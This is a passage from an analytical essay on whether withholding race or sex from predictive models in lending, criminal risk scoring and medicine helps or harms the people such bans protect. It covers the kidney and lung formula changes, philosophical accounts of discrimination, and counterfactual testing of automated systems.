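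Datta and colleagues require the association to run in both directions because enough inputs combined will predict almost any trait, so a one-way test would flag most learned models. Under the two-way test, a step such as "Is income above $50,000?" would rarely count as a proxy for race or sex, since it only loosely indicates either. The nearest case they tested was a set of 125 Japanese credit applications. After they removed sex, the first step in the resulting tree was whether the applicant was jobless, which had an association with sex of only 0.02. A tree trained on American income data began with relationship status, which usually reveals a person's sex because its possible values include "husband" and "wife". Even when the method finds a proxy, a person must still judge whether its use is justified, for instance by a business need.

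However, the answer depends on how the program is written. The bank could rewrite the first tree to check each zip code separately without changing any decisions. No step would then score above 0.5 for association. A regulator who lowered ε to 0.5 to catch the rewritten tree would also forbid the harmless suburban one. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition that ignores how the program is written can meet all four requirements they considered natural. They acknowledge that someone could deliberately evade their own definition.

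Redundant encoding can defeat the method even when nobody is trying to evade it. The software can miss many weak proxies in different parts of a model that each have little influence and matter only in combination. It also needs full access to the model and a record of the trait for a sample of people. It works on fairly simple models such as decision trees and linear formulas, and the researchers expected that deep networks, the kind that predict race from X-rays, would need new techniques.

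## What people gain and lose when a fact is withheld

Withholding a fact changes a model's predictions unless the model can fully reconstruct the fact from other data. Most models reconstruct only part of it, so some people do better and others do worse when it is withheld. Who gains depends on whether the error raises or lowers a person's score and on whether a high score brings help or harm.

### Calibration and women's risk scores

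A risk score is calibrated if its predictions match what happens, so that about 49% of the people with a predicted risk of 49% go on to reoffend. A score can be calibrated for the whole population and still be wrong for each group within it.

US federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which considers an offender's criminal history and other facts but not sex. Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* summarizes a study published in 2016, in which Jennifer Skeem and two colleagues compared the PCRA scores of 14,310 offenders with their later arrests. Among offenders with "moderate" scores (10 to 12), 52% of men and 37% of women were rearrested.

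Suppose this band contains 400 men and 100 women. At those rates, police will rearrest 208 of the men and 37 of the women, a total of 245, or 49% of the band. A prediction of 49% is right for the band as a whole, but it overstates the women's risk by 12 percentage points and understates the men's by 3. The error is larger for women because the band is mostly men, so the average is closer to the men's rate.

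If a man and a woman have the same record but different risks, giving them the same score must be wrong for at least one of them. Yang and Dobbie's bail models would not fix this, since they also give the same score to people who differ only in the protected trait. A blind score can still be calibrated for each group if the permitted facts account for the difference in risk between the groups. The PCRA, which also leaves out race, seems to be calibrated in this way, since a given score went with roughly the same chance of rearrest for Black and white offenders. However, arrests depend on policing as well as on conduct.

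The gap between the sexes was wider for violent crime, with men 2.27 times as likely to be arrested for it as women with the same score. Probation officers use the PCRA to decide how much supervision and support someone needs, so a woman whose score overstates her risk mostly faces too much supervision. If a judge used such a score to sentence her, she might spend longer in prison. Skeem and her colleagues recommended interpreting the scores separately for men and women, the kind of use that Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted in *Loomis*.

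### A lender that ignored race and sex

The same problem affects loan prices. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025, revised 2026), Coots, Bartlett and colleagues audited a large American online platform for personal loans. The platform's software approves and prices loans without human involvement, and its risk model leaves out race and sex. The researchers had repayment records for 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 and all the facts the risk model used, which outside auditors rarely get. Lenders may not ask about race or sex for such loans, so the platform estimated race from surnames and locations, and sex from first names.

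Comparing interest rates alone would not show which borrowers got a good deal, because riskier borrowers should pay more. Comparing default rates can mislead too. Suppose a lender estimates everyone's risk of default perfectly and lends to anyone whose risk is below 10%. If most approved borrowers in one group have a risk of about 2% and most in another have a risk of about 8%, the second group will default more often even though the lender held both to the same standard.

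Coots and colleagues compared profits instead, a test that the economist Gary Becker proposed. If a lender prices risk accurately, loans to every group should earn about the same return. A group whose loans earn less is paying too little for its risk, and one whose loans earn more is paying too much.

Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, while loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8%. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. Black borrowers and men were therefore getting relatively cheap credit, and women were overpaying.

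The researchers considered two innocent explanations for the gaps. A cautious lender might accept lower returns from safer borrowers, but Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups, and the platform was aiming for higher returns from them. Black borrowers and men might also have shopped around more and accepted only good offers. To test this, the researchers used later applications to estimate what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the first offer, and the gaps remained.

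Miscalibration was the most likely cause. The platform would not release its own risk score, so the researchers trained a blind model on the same facts. It clearly underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default and slightly overestimated women's. The platform's actual prices fit this pattern, since at any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men. Nobody knows exactly why, but people with the same income may differ in whether they have relatives who can lend them money in a bad month.

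When the researchers added race and sex to their model, its predictions matched the actual default rates in every group, but its overall accuracy hardly changed. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the model ranked them correctly 66.5% of the time without race and sex and 66.7% with them. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would conclude that leaving out race and sex had harmed nobody.

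The aware model would have lowered approval rates by 3 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.5 for men, and raised them by 1.5 for women and about 1 for other racial groups. It would have raised average interest rates by 0.8 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.3 for men, and left them about the same for everyone else. On this platform, withholding race therefore helped Black borrowers, but withholding sex made women less likely to be approved.

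Adding race and sex to the pricing model would correct the prices, but fair lending law forbids it, and Coots and colleagues present such a model only as an illustration. A lender could look for permitted facts that explain the remaining differences, but the researchers don't know which facts would. They propose that regulators use the profit test to monitor lenders, since it needs only repayment records and borrowers' estimated race and sex. They argue that price gaps unrelated to risk could count as disparate impact, which the CFPB's rule no longer covers.

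The profit test also misses some discrimination. If a lender turned away half of its Black applicants at random and charged the others fairly, its profits would look the same across groups. The study covered only one platform, although other researchers have found that credit scores also tend to underestimate Black borrowers' risk and, among people with poor credit, overestimate women's.

### When a high score brings help

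A borrower gains when a lender underestimates her risk, but a patient usually loses when a doctor underestimates hers, because doctors offer tests and treatment to people at high risk.

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) compares two models that estimate a patient's risk of diabetes from age and body mass index, one of which also uses race and ethnicity. The model without race and ethnicity underestimates the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimates it for white patients. If doctors followed it, some non-white patients would miss screening that would benefit them, and some white patients would have screening they didn't need.

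*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) reports a similar pattern in the records of 477,558 patients, 94% of them white. A model without ethnicity underestimated diabetes risk for Asian and Black patients, and it benefited Asian patients less than a model that included ethnicity. Using a model still benefited every ethnic group.

Each patient may lose little when race is withheld, because withholding it mostly changes the recommendation for patients fairly close to the cut-off, for whom screening is only slightly better or worse than no screening. The size of the loss depends partly on the benefit of catching diabetes early, which is hard to measure. But *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Kent and Goel, 2023) tried different values for detecting a case, and the benefit of using race changed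 relatively little across groups.

### Race in the kidney formula

Many doctors want race removed from medical formulas, but diabetes is an awkward example for them. A growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). The doctors' best-known example is a formula for kidney function. Including race in it delayed Black patients' access to transplants.

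Kidneys filter a waste product called creatinine out of the blood, so doctors use a formula to estimate kidney function from the creatinine that remains. The first widely used formula, from 1999, added 21% to the estimate if the patient was Black, and a 2009 formula reduced the addition to 16%. Researchers had found more creatinine, on average, in Black people than in others with the same measured kidney function, and they attributed this to greater muscle mass. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) calls that explanation a misconception without evidence.

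A higher estimate of kidney function can delay a transplant. American patients who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time only when their estimate falls to 20 or below, and waiting time largely determines who gets the next kidney. The Organ Donation Alliance's *eGFR Patient Notification Letter* (2023) gives the example of two 60-year-old men with the same creatinine level, 3.3 milligrams per deciliter. The formula puts the Black man's estimate at 23.3 and the other man's at 19.2, so only the other man can start building up waiting time.

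In 2021 a task force from two American kidney organizations recommended removing race from the calculation. Researchers refitted the formula to data from Black and other patients together, instead of just dropping the old addition for Black patients. This lowered the estimates for Black patients and raised them for everyone else. Both men in the example would now get about 20.6, and neither would qualify yet. The first man would be closer to the list, but the second would no longer qualify before him.

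The new formula is not clearly more accurate. Its developers compared both versions with directly measured kidney function in 4,050 people. The 2009 formula overestimated Black people's function by a median of 3.7 points and other people's by 0.5. The new one underestimates Black people's function by 3.6 points and overestimates other people's by 3.9, so the gap between the groups' errors more than doubled. These errors favor Black patients who need a transplant, but they could harm a Black patient whose doctor withholds a useful drug because her kidneys look too weak to clear it.

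A second blood test avoids much of this conflict by measuring cystatin C, a protein that kidneys also filter out. Formulas that use both cystatin C and creatinine but not race were more accurate than the new creatinine formula, with smaller differences between Black patients and others. Adding the cystatin C test worked better than either using race or only removing it.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for American transplant lists, banned race-based estimates of kidney function from July 27, 2022. In January 2023 it gave transplant centers a year to identify Black candidates whom the old formulas had delayed and restore their lost waiting time. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had regained a median of 1.7 years, according to HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026). Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, whose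 study HealthDay describes, linked the waiting-time policy to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and found no significant change among other candidates.

Kidneys are scarce, so moving some people up the list should move others down. But other candidates outnumbered Black candidates by more than two to one. If every additional transplant for a Black candidate had meant one fewer for someone else, the other candidates would have lost about 2.4 transplants per 1,000 listings, which may be too few to detect.

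Many Black kidney transplant candidates had no waiting time restored. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues found that 109 of 274 potentially eligible patients had time restored, gaining 2.7 years on average and 21 years in one case. Another 104 had no old test results that could show when they would have qualified, and nine had died. In a national study, Jesse Schold found that 32% of Black candidates' listings received extra waiting time, with differences between transplant centers. He suggests in Glasgow (2026), *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting*, that patients with better access to care probably had more old results to use.

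The transplant network also had to use race to correct the harm. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* describes the policy, which covers Black candidates who joined the list before the ban. If hospitals had deleted race from their records when they dropped the formula, they could not have identified these patients.

### Race and normal lungs

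To test a patient's lungs, a doctor has the patient blow into a spirometer and compares the result with what is normal for healthy people of the same age, sex and height. Older equations for calculating the normal result also included race, and predicted lower results for Black and Asian people. A Black man therefore had to do worse than a white man before his doctor would call his lungs abnormal.

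In 2022 the Global Lung Function Initiative, an international research group, published equations that omit race and amount to a weighted average across racial groups. The American Thoracic Society endorsed them, and hospitals have been adopting them. The table shows the projected changes if every American doctor, employer and benefits office used them.

| | Black Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
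| People with low lung function but no sign of obstructed airways | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
| Adults whose lungs meet the standard for firefighters | 754,000 fewer | 1.27 million more |
| Annual disability pay for veterans | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

The firefighting figures include many people who would never apply for the job, but Black Americans still both gain and lose from the switch to race-neutral equations. A lower lung function rating could get a Black veteran more disability pay, but it could also end a Black firefighter's career. Surgeons who saw results from the race-neutral equations were less likely to recommend lung cancer operations for Black patients, which might spare some of them dangerous complications and deny others a cure.

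Both sets of equations are about equally good at ranking people by their risk of breathing problems, hospital admission and death, so we can't choose between them on overall accuracy. They differ in where they put the line between normal and abnormal for each group.

The race-based equations set the cutoff for normal lung function using healthy people of the same race. That seems reasonable unless the "healthy" Black volunteers had already suffered more lung damage, for instance from polluted air, in which case the equations would treat that damage as normal. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* offers some evidence for this from one medical center. The lung function of Black patients whose results changed from normal to abnormal under the new race-neutral equations later followed a similar course to that of Black patients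 whose results were abnormal under both. White patients whose results changed from abnormal to normal resembled those whose results were normal under both. This suggests that the new labels are more accurate, at least for that center's patients.

Lung patients have had less help with past errors than kidney patients. *Efforts Underway to End Race-Based Lung Function Assessments*, from Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group that has switched to the new equations, warns that the old ones may have led to underestimates of the payments people were due.

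### When a restriction hurts the people it protects

Opponents of input restrictions can cite the women who overpaid for their loans and the Asian patients who would miss diabetes screening. A ban on using sex or race is supposed to protect these people, so if it leaves them worse off, its supporters need another reason to support it.

The best reply is that decision-makers owe people more than accuracy. A Black borrower who was certain to repay would pay more under the aware lending model because of her group's average, like the women in *Manhart* who would die young. Calibrating by group doesn't resolve her objection, because it only replaces one average with another. A woman in the PCRA's moderate band who will never reoffend has a predicted risk of 49% if the score leaves out sex and 37% if it includes it, and both predictions are too high.

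This reply is stronger for loans and criminal sentences than for medicine, where the patient usually wants the most accurate estimate. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) lists four arguments against using race in medical predictions: race is a social concept, not a biological one; nobody has shown that it causes the illness being predicted; using it may worsen inequalities; and using it offends many people. The economist Charles Manski has questioned all four.

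The first two arguments are weak, because a social category can predict illness through how its members live and are treated, and a predictor need not be a cause. The argument about inequality applies to the kidney formula, which delayed transplants for Black patients, but not to the diabetes model, in which using race would get more Black and Asian patients screened. Offense could be a reason to leave race out even when using it would improve care, but a doctor who relied on that reason would have to explain to an Asian patient with undiagnosed diabetes why avoiding offense was worth missing her disease.

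## Whether ignoring a fact matters when the outcome is the same

Withholding a fact from a decision-maker usually helps some people and harms others, but sometimes the decision-maker would reach the same result either way. If the restriction still matters in those cases, the reason must be something other than its effect on who gets what. Whether such a reason exists depends partly on what "the same result" means.

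### Three kinds of agreement

Suppose 100 people in a town are awaiting trial, 50 of them Black and 50 white, and the court has room to jail 30. Every Black defendant lives east of the river and every white defendant lives west of it. The table shows three pairs of systems the court might use to choose the 30.

| What the pair has in common | One system | The other system |
|---|---|---|
| The same number jailed from each group | Jails the people who have missed the most court dates, 20 Black and 10 white | Draws 20 Black and 10 white defendants by lot |
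| The same decision for every actual defendant | Counts missed dates and adds a point for being Black | Counts missed dates and adds a point for living east of the river |
| The same decision for every possible defendant | Counts missed dates | Counts missed dates, adds a point for being Black, then subtracts it |

Counting missed court dates and drawing lots give the same totals, but on average only ten people would go to jail under both methods, eight of them Black and two white. Using the race point or the address point sends exactly the same people to jail, but the results would differ if a Black defendant moved west.

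If a system adds a point for a person's race and then subtracts it, the decision cannot change for anyone, real or hypothetical. A learned network could do something similar without anyone planning it, if one part detected race and another part canceled the effect.

The anti-classification formula requires the same decision for any two people who differ only in a protected trait. If it covered only the town's actual defendants, the race point would pass, because no two of them live on the same side of the river but differ in race. The formula therefore has to cover hypothetical people too. The race point then fails, while the address point passes. The canceled race point also passes, because the formula does not restrict how a decision is reached.

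Davies and Douglas (2020), in *Learning to Discriminate*, use the term "perfect proxy" for facts that work like the address in this town, so that once a system has them, adding race would change nobody's risk classification. They ask whether using a perfect proxy for race in sentencing is as wrong as using race openly, and find that the answer depends on what makes discrimination wrong.

### The outcome view

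One answer is that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* describes Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's version of this view, in which harm matters more if it falls on people who are already badly off and do not deserve it. On this view, drawing lots is worse than counting missed dates because it jails people who would probably have come to court. But the race point and the address point jail the same people, so they do the same harm unless people find one more humiliating.

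If only outcomes matter, a ban on using a fact is just a tool for improving them, and decision-makers should drop it where it does more harm than good. A ban on using race in diabetes screening may be one such case.

*Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) argues that a preference for fairness should change only how people use an algorithm's predictions, for instance by setting different cut-offs for different groups, and not how the algorithm makes them. In the paper's example from college admissions, including race as an input could make the results both more equal and more efficient.

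Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, extend the argument to biased records. They imagine an employer who wants to hire more people from a disadvantaged group but has only performance reviews that may be biased against it. They argue that the employer should still train an algorithm on the reviews, and give it group membership too, as long as the reviews contain some information about who works well. The employer should then allow for the bias when deciding whom to hire.

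That advice is hard to follow because the employer needs to know roughly how biased the reviews are, and American law bars employers from using different cut-offs by race on employment tests. An employer who cannot correct for bias afterwards may have a better reason to restrict the inputs.

*Algorithm Design* analyzes the similar position of a regulator who controls only the inputs. It considers every policymaker who wants fewer errors in each group and a smaller gap between the groups, however they trade these off. A ban on group identity leaves all of them worse off if, for each group, the algorithm that makes the fewest possible errors for that group makes fewer errors for it than for the other group. Whether this condition holds depends on the other inputs. It may fail if, say, hospitals keep better records on rich patients than on poor ones, and then at least some policymakers lose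 nothing from a ban.

The paper also shows that banning the use of one fact can give policymakers a reason to ban another. If colleges may consider race, banning test scores that affect decisions makes every such policymaker worse off. But when colleges may not consider it, as in the United States since 2023, some policymakers would do best to ban test scores too.

### Respect, meaning and freedom

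Suppose an employer fires a woman because he is sexist. He convinces everyone that her work was poor, she soon finds a better-paid job, and the firing has no effect on other women. An employer who fired her because her work really was poor would have produced the same outcome. Yet most people would say the sexist employer wronged her, and it is hard to explain why in terms of harm.

Lippert-Rasmussen has suggested that the sexist employer shows bad character but does nothing impermissible. Richard Arneson replies instead that the employer breaks a rule against discrimination, and that this rule does more good than harm if everyone follows it. This condemns the firing for an odd reason, since the woman's complaint is that he fired her for being a woman, not that he weakened a useful rule.

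Eidelson (2015), in *Discrimination and Disrespect*, argues that discrimination is wrong in itself when it shows disrespect for someone as a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks the disrespect lies in how people deliberate. A sexist employer, for example, gives a woman's interests less weight than they deserve. An employer who did this while knowing that women were his equals would be at least as disrespectful as one who believed they were worth less.

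On this account, we cannot tell from a list of inputs whether the town's court disrespects anyone. If officials chose the address point to jail Black residents, it is as disrespectful as the race point. If a judge added the race point only because it predicted missed court dates, and she cared as much about a Black defendant's freedom as about a white one's, it is less clear that she discounted anyone's interests. She might still fail to respect people by not treating them as individuals.

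Deborah Hellman judges an act by what it expresses rather than by what the person doing it thinks. She argues that treating people worse because of a trait is wrong when it demeans them. Whether it demeans them depends on how others have treated people with that trait in the past, and on whether the person acting has power over them, as a court does.

The race point would clearly demean Black defendants. Davies and Douglas use an invented example to argue that a perfect proxy for race can also be demeaning. The people of Springfield hate the people of Shelbyville. Everyone in Springfield is white, everyone in Shelbyville is Black, and racism in Springfield drove out Shelbyville's founders, but nobody in either town knows any of this. A Springfielder who says he wants nothing to do with anyone from Shelbyville is unpleasant, but his words hardly express racial disrespect. Once most people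 in Springfield know these facts, the same words become racially demeaning, even from someone who still doesn't know them. Davies and Douglas think this would be much less clear if Springfield were 55% white and Shelbyville 55% Black.

By the same reasoning, the address point would come to mean much the same as the race point, since everyone in town knows who lives where. A published score sheet that added a point for being Black might also demean Black defendants, even if the next line subtracted the point.

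Critics doubt that such meanings matter by themselves. Suppose a tourist uses a slur without knowing it is one, he had no reason to know better, and nobody is hurt. It is hard to say what he did wrong. If someone is hurt, or he was careless, the harm or the carelessness explains the wrong. The objection is strongest for a score sheet that nobody outside the court sees.

Sophia Moreau thinks discrimination can fail to treat people as equals in several ways. It can keep a group subordinate, or deny people goods they need to take a full part in society. It can also limit their deliberative freedom, which is the freedom to decide things like where to live or work without always having to treat one of their traits as a drawback.

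This freedom depends on what would happen if someone chose differently, so comparing actual decisions may not reveal its loss. A Black resident could avoid the address point by moving west, but he would keep the race point wherever he lived. The address point still penalizes him for living where all his Black neighbors live. Drawing lots takes away a different freedom, because a defendant who has always come to court is as likely to go to jail as anyone else in his group.

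Hellman and others have questioned whether deliberative freedom is separate from subordination. A trait weighs on someone's every decision only if it brings disadvantages in many parts of life, which usually means people with that trait already have a lower standing.

### Being treated as an individual

Many people object to racial profiling because it judges people by their group. Taken literally, this objection would rule out nearly every prediction, just as the reasoning in *Manhart* would rule out most insurance. Hinsch points out that everyone relies on group patterns, including women who expect discrimination from employers because other women have faced it.

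A narrower version of the objection is that race is too coarse. Davies and Douglas attribute this idea to the philosopher Laurence Thomas, who complained that profiling uses race and ignores facts that would allow finer distinctions. Learned models do well by this standard because they can use hundreds of facts about each person. But they do about equally well by it with or without race, so the objection does not support a ban on using race.

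In *Treating People as Individuals*, Eidelson (2013) argues that treating people as individuals does not mean avoiding generalizations about them. In a later article in the *Yale Law Journal*, Eidelson explains that it means taking proper account of what someone's self-defining choices reveal about her. This does not in itself require colorblindness, because a decision-maker can know a person's race and still give her choices their due. Ignoring race is not enough either, since a judge who ignores both a defendant's race and the ten years she has spent rebuilding her life does not treat her as an individual.

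Drawing lots does worst on this account because it ignores everything the defendants have chosen to do. The race point and the address point are harder to separate, because where someone lives can be a self-defining choice but may not be a choice in a town this segregated.

*Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* concludes that this failure, however it is interpreted, cannot fully explain what makes wrongful stereotyping wrong, but still gives the failure a limited role in the explanation.

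### Excluding reasons and excluding information

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's concept of an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act for certain other reasons, can describe a duty to ignore something. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, counts the concept among Raz's signature contributions and notes that he used it to explain legitimate authority but also found such reasons everywhere outside the law.

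In one of Raz's examples, Colin promises his wife that he will make decisions about their son's education only for the boy's sake. Colin would like to give up his job and write a book, which he couldn't afford to do if he had to pay school fees. That is a reason to choose a free school, and the promise doesn't weaken it, but the promise excludes it however strong it is. If the free school is also better for the boy, Colin should choose it for that reason. Choosing it for the sake of the book would break the promise, even though the boy would go to the same school.

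Philosophers disagree about how much an exclusionary reason demands. On one view, Colin may think about the book as long as it does not move him to act, while on another he must leave it out of his deliberations altogether. The same disagreement arises over the canceled race point, because race enters the system's calculation but does not affect the decision.

Daniel Whiting argues that exclusionary reasons do not exist, because nobody can choose which reasons to act for. Noam Gur accepts that they might exist but thinks it unreasonable to exclude a valid reason completely. Gur's objection has some force in triage, where a rule that made doctors disregard disability completely would harm a patient whose coma score is low only because she has never been able to speak.

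In *Information and invariance in normative choice*, Amartya Sen (2011) analyzes exclusion in terms of information instead of motives. He observes that we can understand any principle by the information it requires and the information it "rules out", which nobody may use directly. For example, a principle that tells a hospital to save as many lives as possible rules out information about whose lives they are. We can state such a principle exactly by saying which changes must leave the decision the same, as the anti-classification formula does for protected traits.

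An older condition of this kind is anonymity, which requires that swapping who is who must not change the decision. Suppose *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ are the facts about *n* people, and *d*ᵢ is the decision about person *i*. Anonymity requires that, for every way *σ* of reordering the people,

*d*ᵢ(*x*_σ(1), …, *x*_σ(n)) = *d*_σ(i)(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ).

If Anna and Ben swap all their facts, they must swap decisions too. This requirement prevents a judge from favoring Anna because she is his niece, provided that being his niece does not count as one of the facts. But it does not prevent him from jailing every Black defendant, because Ben's race would pass to Anna along with his other facts. To exclude race, a rule must also meet the anti-classification formula.

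Conditions like these apply only to a decision's inputs and output, so they cannot distinguish a system that cancels the race point from one that never receives race. Raz's idea can distinguish them, at least if excluding a reason means not considering it.

### Scanlon on permissibility

More generally, T. M. Scanlon argued in 2008 that a decision-maker's reasons usually cannot make an otherwise acceptable decision wrong. Someone who rescues a drowning man only because he hopes for a reward has still done what he should. His reason affects the meaning of the rescue and what the rescued man should think of him, but not whether the rescue was permissible.

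Suppose a doctor gives the last ventilator to the patient with a much better chance of survival, as the hospital's rules require, but does so out of contempt for the other patient's ethnicity. Scanlon's argument seems right here. Giving the ventilator to the other patient would have been wrong, so it is hard to see how the doctor was wrong not to do it.

Scanlon himself treated discrimination as an exception in some cases. An employer who may dismiss staff for almost any reason still may not dismiss someone for being a woman. This suggests that reasons matter most where the decision-maker has discretion. If the two patients had equal chances, the doctor would be permitted to treat either, but it would still be wrong to choose by ethnicity.

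Larry Alexander rejects the exception, holding that Scanlon's general point defeats the disrespect view altogether, so we can condemn the sexist employer's character but not the firing. Garrett Cullity and Daniel Wodak replied in 2025 that bad attitudes do not usually make a permissible act wrong, but can do so when people act on them against a marginalized group. The group's low social standing consists partly in others treating its members with such attitudes, so each act is part of the injustice. Their reply explains why the firing was wrong, but it helps less when the victim's group is not marginalized, as when an employer rejects a man out of dislike for men.

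### A machine without attitudes

Eidelson (2021) writes in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* that predictive algorithms have "no positive or negative attitudes toward any of the people" they assess. If discrimination is wrong only because of the discriminator's attitudes, a model cannot discriminate wrongfully by itself. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) considers this conclusion and adds that a model's decisions might still be morally wrong for another reason.

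People choose the model's inputs, what it predicts and where to set the cut-off. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) argues that only the people who develop or deploy an algorithm can hold disrespectful attitudes. It also mentions Tal Zarsky's suggestion that failing to prevent discrimination could be demeaning, at least in obvious cases. Moreau makes a similar argument about indirect discrimination, which she treats as a kind of negligence. An employer who never asks whether a policy harms one group unfairly fails to give that group's interests equal weight, even if he means its members no harm.

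Suppose the town's court buys a learned model, and nobody realizes that it uses addresses as a stand-in for race. If the developers and officials took reasonable care, they have not disrespected anyone. Then a test reveals what the model does. If the officials keep using it, others can judge their reasons. They may have looked for an equally accurate model and found none, or they may not care. The model's decisions are the same before and after the test, but the disrespect, if any, begins when the officials decide to keep it.

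Hellman's view is easier to apply to software because it does not require the software to have an attitude. Davies and Douglas think that using a sentencing tool that contains a perfect proxy for an oppressed racial group would plausibly express racial disrespect if people widely know about the proxy, the tool's users make no effort to reduce its effects on the group, and the group's members reasonably take this as indifference to past injustice. A language model that writes out its reasons can also express disrespect directly. If it wrote that it had rejected an applicant partly for being Black, that sentence would be demeaning to read even if the model had no attitudes.

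The canceled race point is different if it arises by accident inside a network, because nobody decided to consider race, no defendant is worse off, and nobody may ever find out. Raz's idea doesn't support an objection here, since it applies to agents who act for reasons, and a network that predicts missed court dates is hardly such an agent. The objection to considering race largely disappears unless developers knew about the point or it might affect later decisions.

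Perfect proxies also complicate the usual division between direct and indirect discrimination. *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect* (Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen) argues that some algorithmic discrimination belongs to a third category. The system does not explicitly represent the trait, as direct discrimination would require, but its decisions follow the trait so closely that the system works as if it did. In *Wrongful Discrimination* (2025), Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that accounts based on harm, disrespect and unequal relations all explain algorithmic discrimination less well than they explain typical direct discrimination, and he doubts that any single account will succeed.

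These differences may justify different rules for people and software. *Stretching Human Laws* (2022) warns that laws written for human decision-makers can hurt the people they are meant to protect when courts apply them to machines. It recommends letting hiring software use race in training but not when assessing applicants, much as Yang and Dobbie recommend for bail. A manager could not reliably do the same, because she cannot forget an applicant's race when she meets him.

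### Restrictions as safeguards

Someone who cares only about outcomes can still support a restriction that makes some decisions worse, for example because it prevents more mistakes than it causes. Suppose that in 1,000 bail hearings, knowing defendants' race would help judges correct 20 mistakes, but stereotypes would lead them to make 50 new ones. A ban would leave the 20 uncorrected and prevent the 50, so there would be 30 fewer mistakes overall. Judges couldn't do better by using race only when it helps, because they can't tell which cases those are.

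This argument is weaker for a model. Developers can compare its errors on past cases with and without race, and leave race out only if including it makes the predictions worse. But this comparison depends on accurate records. Where policing is biased, a model that predicts arrests more accurately may be worse at predicting what people did.

A second reason is that biased decision-makers can abuse the facts they are allowed to use. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, note that the ambiguity of human decisions often makes it extremely hard for courts to tell whether anyone discriminated. Rambachan and colleagues model this problem with a regulator who doesn't know which employers want to discriminate or which facts predict good work. Each extra fact that employers may use can improve their predictions, but it can also give a biased employer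 a new way to screen people out. In the model, the best rules are much like existing law, in that they ban the use of protected traits and test for disparate impact.

If employers use algorithms and disclose the data, the training procedure and the decision rule, the regulator can see which facts are predictive. It can then require every employer with the same kind of applicants to use the same decision rule. Rambachan and colleagues find that in that case the regulator should let the algorithms use any predictive fact, and that discrimination falls to zero.

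The result depends on the strong assumptions that everyone agrees on what counts as a good employee and that the groups do not differ in average productivity once the other facts are known. Full disclosure is also rare, and Northpointe refused it for COMPAS. Where companies can refuse disclosure, the argument for disclosure becomes an argument for keeping the restriction.

Davies and Douglas also cite Adam Hosein's argument that racial profiling makes members of the profiled groups distrust the state and can alienate them from its institutions. That is a harm even if profiling changes nobody's sentence. But a court could avoid this harm by using a perfect proxy in secret. Davies and Douglas grant that secrecy would prevent some humiliation, but object that it may violate a democratic requirement that the public be able to scrutinize how the state treats people. The secret could also come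 out, which might damage trust more than open profiling would have.

Restrictions can also make decisions more predictable. If a disabled patient knows that a hospital will not use her disability to lower her priority, she has less reason to hide it from a doctor who needs to know. The American ban on using genetic test results in health insurance has a similar purpose. This benefit is smaller if a model can infer the fact from other records, since the patient cannot know what it will infer.

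These practical reasons also count against the canceled race point. It changes no decision now, but a later update that deleted the subtraction would leave a system that jails people for being Black. In a learned network, the cancellation might also fail for defendants unlike those in the training data, so the two systems' decisions might not match in every possible case. An official who cared only about outcomes would therefore have reason to prefer the system that never receives race, if it were equally accurate.

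## Testing a system from outside

A defendant cannot inspect a court's software to see whether it adds points for race, and the company that sells it may refuse to show her. An auditor who cannot see the code can still give the software cases and compare its decisions. The usual method is the counterfactual test, in which the auditor changes only the forbidden fact in a case and checks whether the decision changes.

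### How the counterfactual test works

Suppose the system approves loans and the forbidden fact is sex. The tester takes *n* applications and makes two copies of each, identical except that one says "man" and the other "woman". Write *x*ᵢ for everything else in application *i*, and let *d* be 1 if the system approves and 0 if it refuses. Two statistics summarize the results:

flip rate = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*d*(*x*ᵢ, woman) − *d*(*x*ᵢ, man)|

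average difference = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [*d*(*x*ᵢ, woman) − *d*(*x*ᵢ, man)]

If changing "man" to "woman" in 1,000 applications turns 40 refusals into approvals and 10 approvals into refusals, the flip rate is 5% and the average difference is 3 percentage points in women's favor. If 25 had changed in each direction, the average difference would be zero, but sex would still have decided 50 applications. The average difference shows which sex gains overall, but the anti-classification formula forbids any flip, so the flip rate is the better measure of whether a system obeys an input restriction.

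Language models are harder to test because their output is partly random, so the same application can get different decisions. If 4% of decisions change when the tester submits an identical application twice, a 5% change when only the applicant's sex is altered is weak evidence that sex affects the decision. The tester has to measure this background rate before interpreting the results.

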